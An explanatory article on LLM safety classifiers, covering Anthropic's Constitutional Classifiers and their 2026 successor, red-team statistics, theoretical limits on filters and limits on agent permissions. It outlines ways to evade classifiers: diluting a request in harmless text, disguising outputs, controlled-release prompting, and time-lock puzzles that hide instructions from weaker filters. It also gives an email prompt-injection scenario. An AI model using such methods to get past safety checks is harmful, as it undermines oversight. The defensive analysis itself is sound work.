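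In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks on the prototype, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer all ten target questions in substantial detail. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical.

A later version, trained to detect information about chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It also increased computing costs by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 participants in a public test spent about 3,700 hours attacking a protected model in February 2025. Four got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them using a universal jailbreak.

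### What changed in the 2026 successor

Further tests of the 2025 design exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could spread a harmful request across harmless text, or get the main model to answer in terms that looked harmless to a classifier without access to the request. These attacks also made the main model less capable. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. The researchers expect that attackers could find methods that reduce its capability less.

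The successor, which appeared at ICLR 2026, uses an exchange classifier to check inputs and outputs together. The classifier processes the request first, then checks the answer in batches as the main model writes it, with the request still in context. The researchers later added a first stage that uses less compute, then replaced that stage with the activation probe mentioned earlier. For exchanges that the probe sends on to the larger classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

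The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Extra compute (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
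| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that screening now takes less compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production system adds roughly 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

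The refusal rate fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop by comparing it with the 0.38-point increase measured in 2025. But the researchers' own version of the 2025 design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is just under a third. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the production system.

The evidence on resistance to attack is promising but limited. In an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system and no universal jailbreak. If the attempts were independent, one success in 198,000 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.028 per 1,000, which is above the 0.019 per 1,000 measured for the 2025 design. The systems tested also protected different main models, and the researchers changed the rewards and some of the questions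 partway through. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade either, but outside experts using automated tools later found one after considerable effort.

Neither paper reports detection by input length. The 2025 prototype's training data included automatically generated attacks, some of them long, but the later version's training left these out. None of the successful attacks on the prototype used a known technique that fills a long prompt with examples, which is slightly encouraging. The 2026 paper limits the exchanges in its probe analysis to 20,000 tokens, barely more than the average input in the 2025 sample. An operator therefore can't infer from these results how well either system screens a 100,000-token document.

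Judging the input and output together could also bring dilution back. At average lengths, the answer would make up only 3% of what the exchange classifier reads, but all of what an output-only classifier reads. The researchers note that a service can use both classifiers, and an operator with long inputs could test whether each catches attacks that the other misses. Another option is to run a probe on the answer, which Anthropic's production system already does as the main model writes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* leaves probing the answer to future work.

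### The limit on any weaker filter

A screening model that uses far less computation than the main model is limited in what it can detect. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues found that attackers can exploit this difference in computation in deployed chat services, and concluded that input filters can't be the only defence (*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, 2025, published at USENIX Security 2026).

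In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and co-authors prove a theoretical version of this limit. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working at once. One kind of puzzle asks the solver to square a number *r* a total of *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. The solution is:

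*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

With *r* = 3, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, ten squarings give 4. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Dividing 2^10 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, leaves a remainder of 4, so the maker only has to divide 3^4, or 81, by 77 and take the remainder, which is also 4. In a real puzzle, everyone else has to do all the squarings because *n* is too large for them to factor.

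The researchers describe a main model that solves such a puzzle and follows a harmful instruction locked inside it. A filter that runs much faster than the main model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. This limit remains even if the filter reads every token and there is no dilution.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography but unproven. It also assumes that the filter is significantly faster than the main model, that innocent prompts are varied, and that the filter can't use the main model's internal workings. Most importantly, someone has to build the main model to solve these puzzles. Ball and co-authors accept that such a model may seem contrived, but point out that weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks, such as a theft of more than $60 million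 in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. These attacks are a reason for caution, but they don't show how often a particular filter will fail.

A second theorem covers output filters. For any main model, there can be another model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem applies when the harm is hard to recognise from the text, as in the paper's example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The researchers accept that an output filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much closer to this case.

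The theorems therefore don't rule out several defences. An operator can check answers for recognisable harm, or use a screening model as capable as the main model, though that is expensive. Activation probes also fall outside the main theorem because they use the main model's internal states, but this doesn't prove that they work. The proofs support the claim that no method of building external filters works for every possible model, which is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that such filters can't make AI systems safe. A filter can still stop most of the attacks that a real service receives.

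### Limiting what the main model may do

When screening fails, the harm depends on what the main model can do. Suppose an assistant that summarises email receives 1,000 messages with planted instructions to forward private correspondence. If screening misses 20% of them and the main model follows the instructions in 10% of those it reads, the assistant will leak correspondence 20 times. Halving the share that screening misses would reduce the leaks to 10. Removing the assistant's permission to send email would reduce them to zero, regardless of how long the messages were or how many screening missed.

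Many services can restrict the main model without removing a feature. An assistant can draft an email for the user to send, or send only to addresses that the user has approved. An agent can have access to one folder instead of a whole drive. The service can also revoke the agent's permission to send or delete things once it has read text from an outside source, until the user restores that permission. The software that carries out the actions has to enforce these limits, because an attack may cause the main model to ignore an instruction to follow them.

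These limits make users do more themselves. Someone who asks an agent to process 50 invoices won't want to confirm 50 steps, and people who see too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them. It makes sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, and to show exactly what the agent is about to do.

Restricting the main model's actions can't prevent harm caused by the text it writes. The model can write weapon instructions without tools, so a service that faces this risk still depends on its output check and the model's safety training. An assistant that can only read email can still write a false summary, and the user may act on it.
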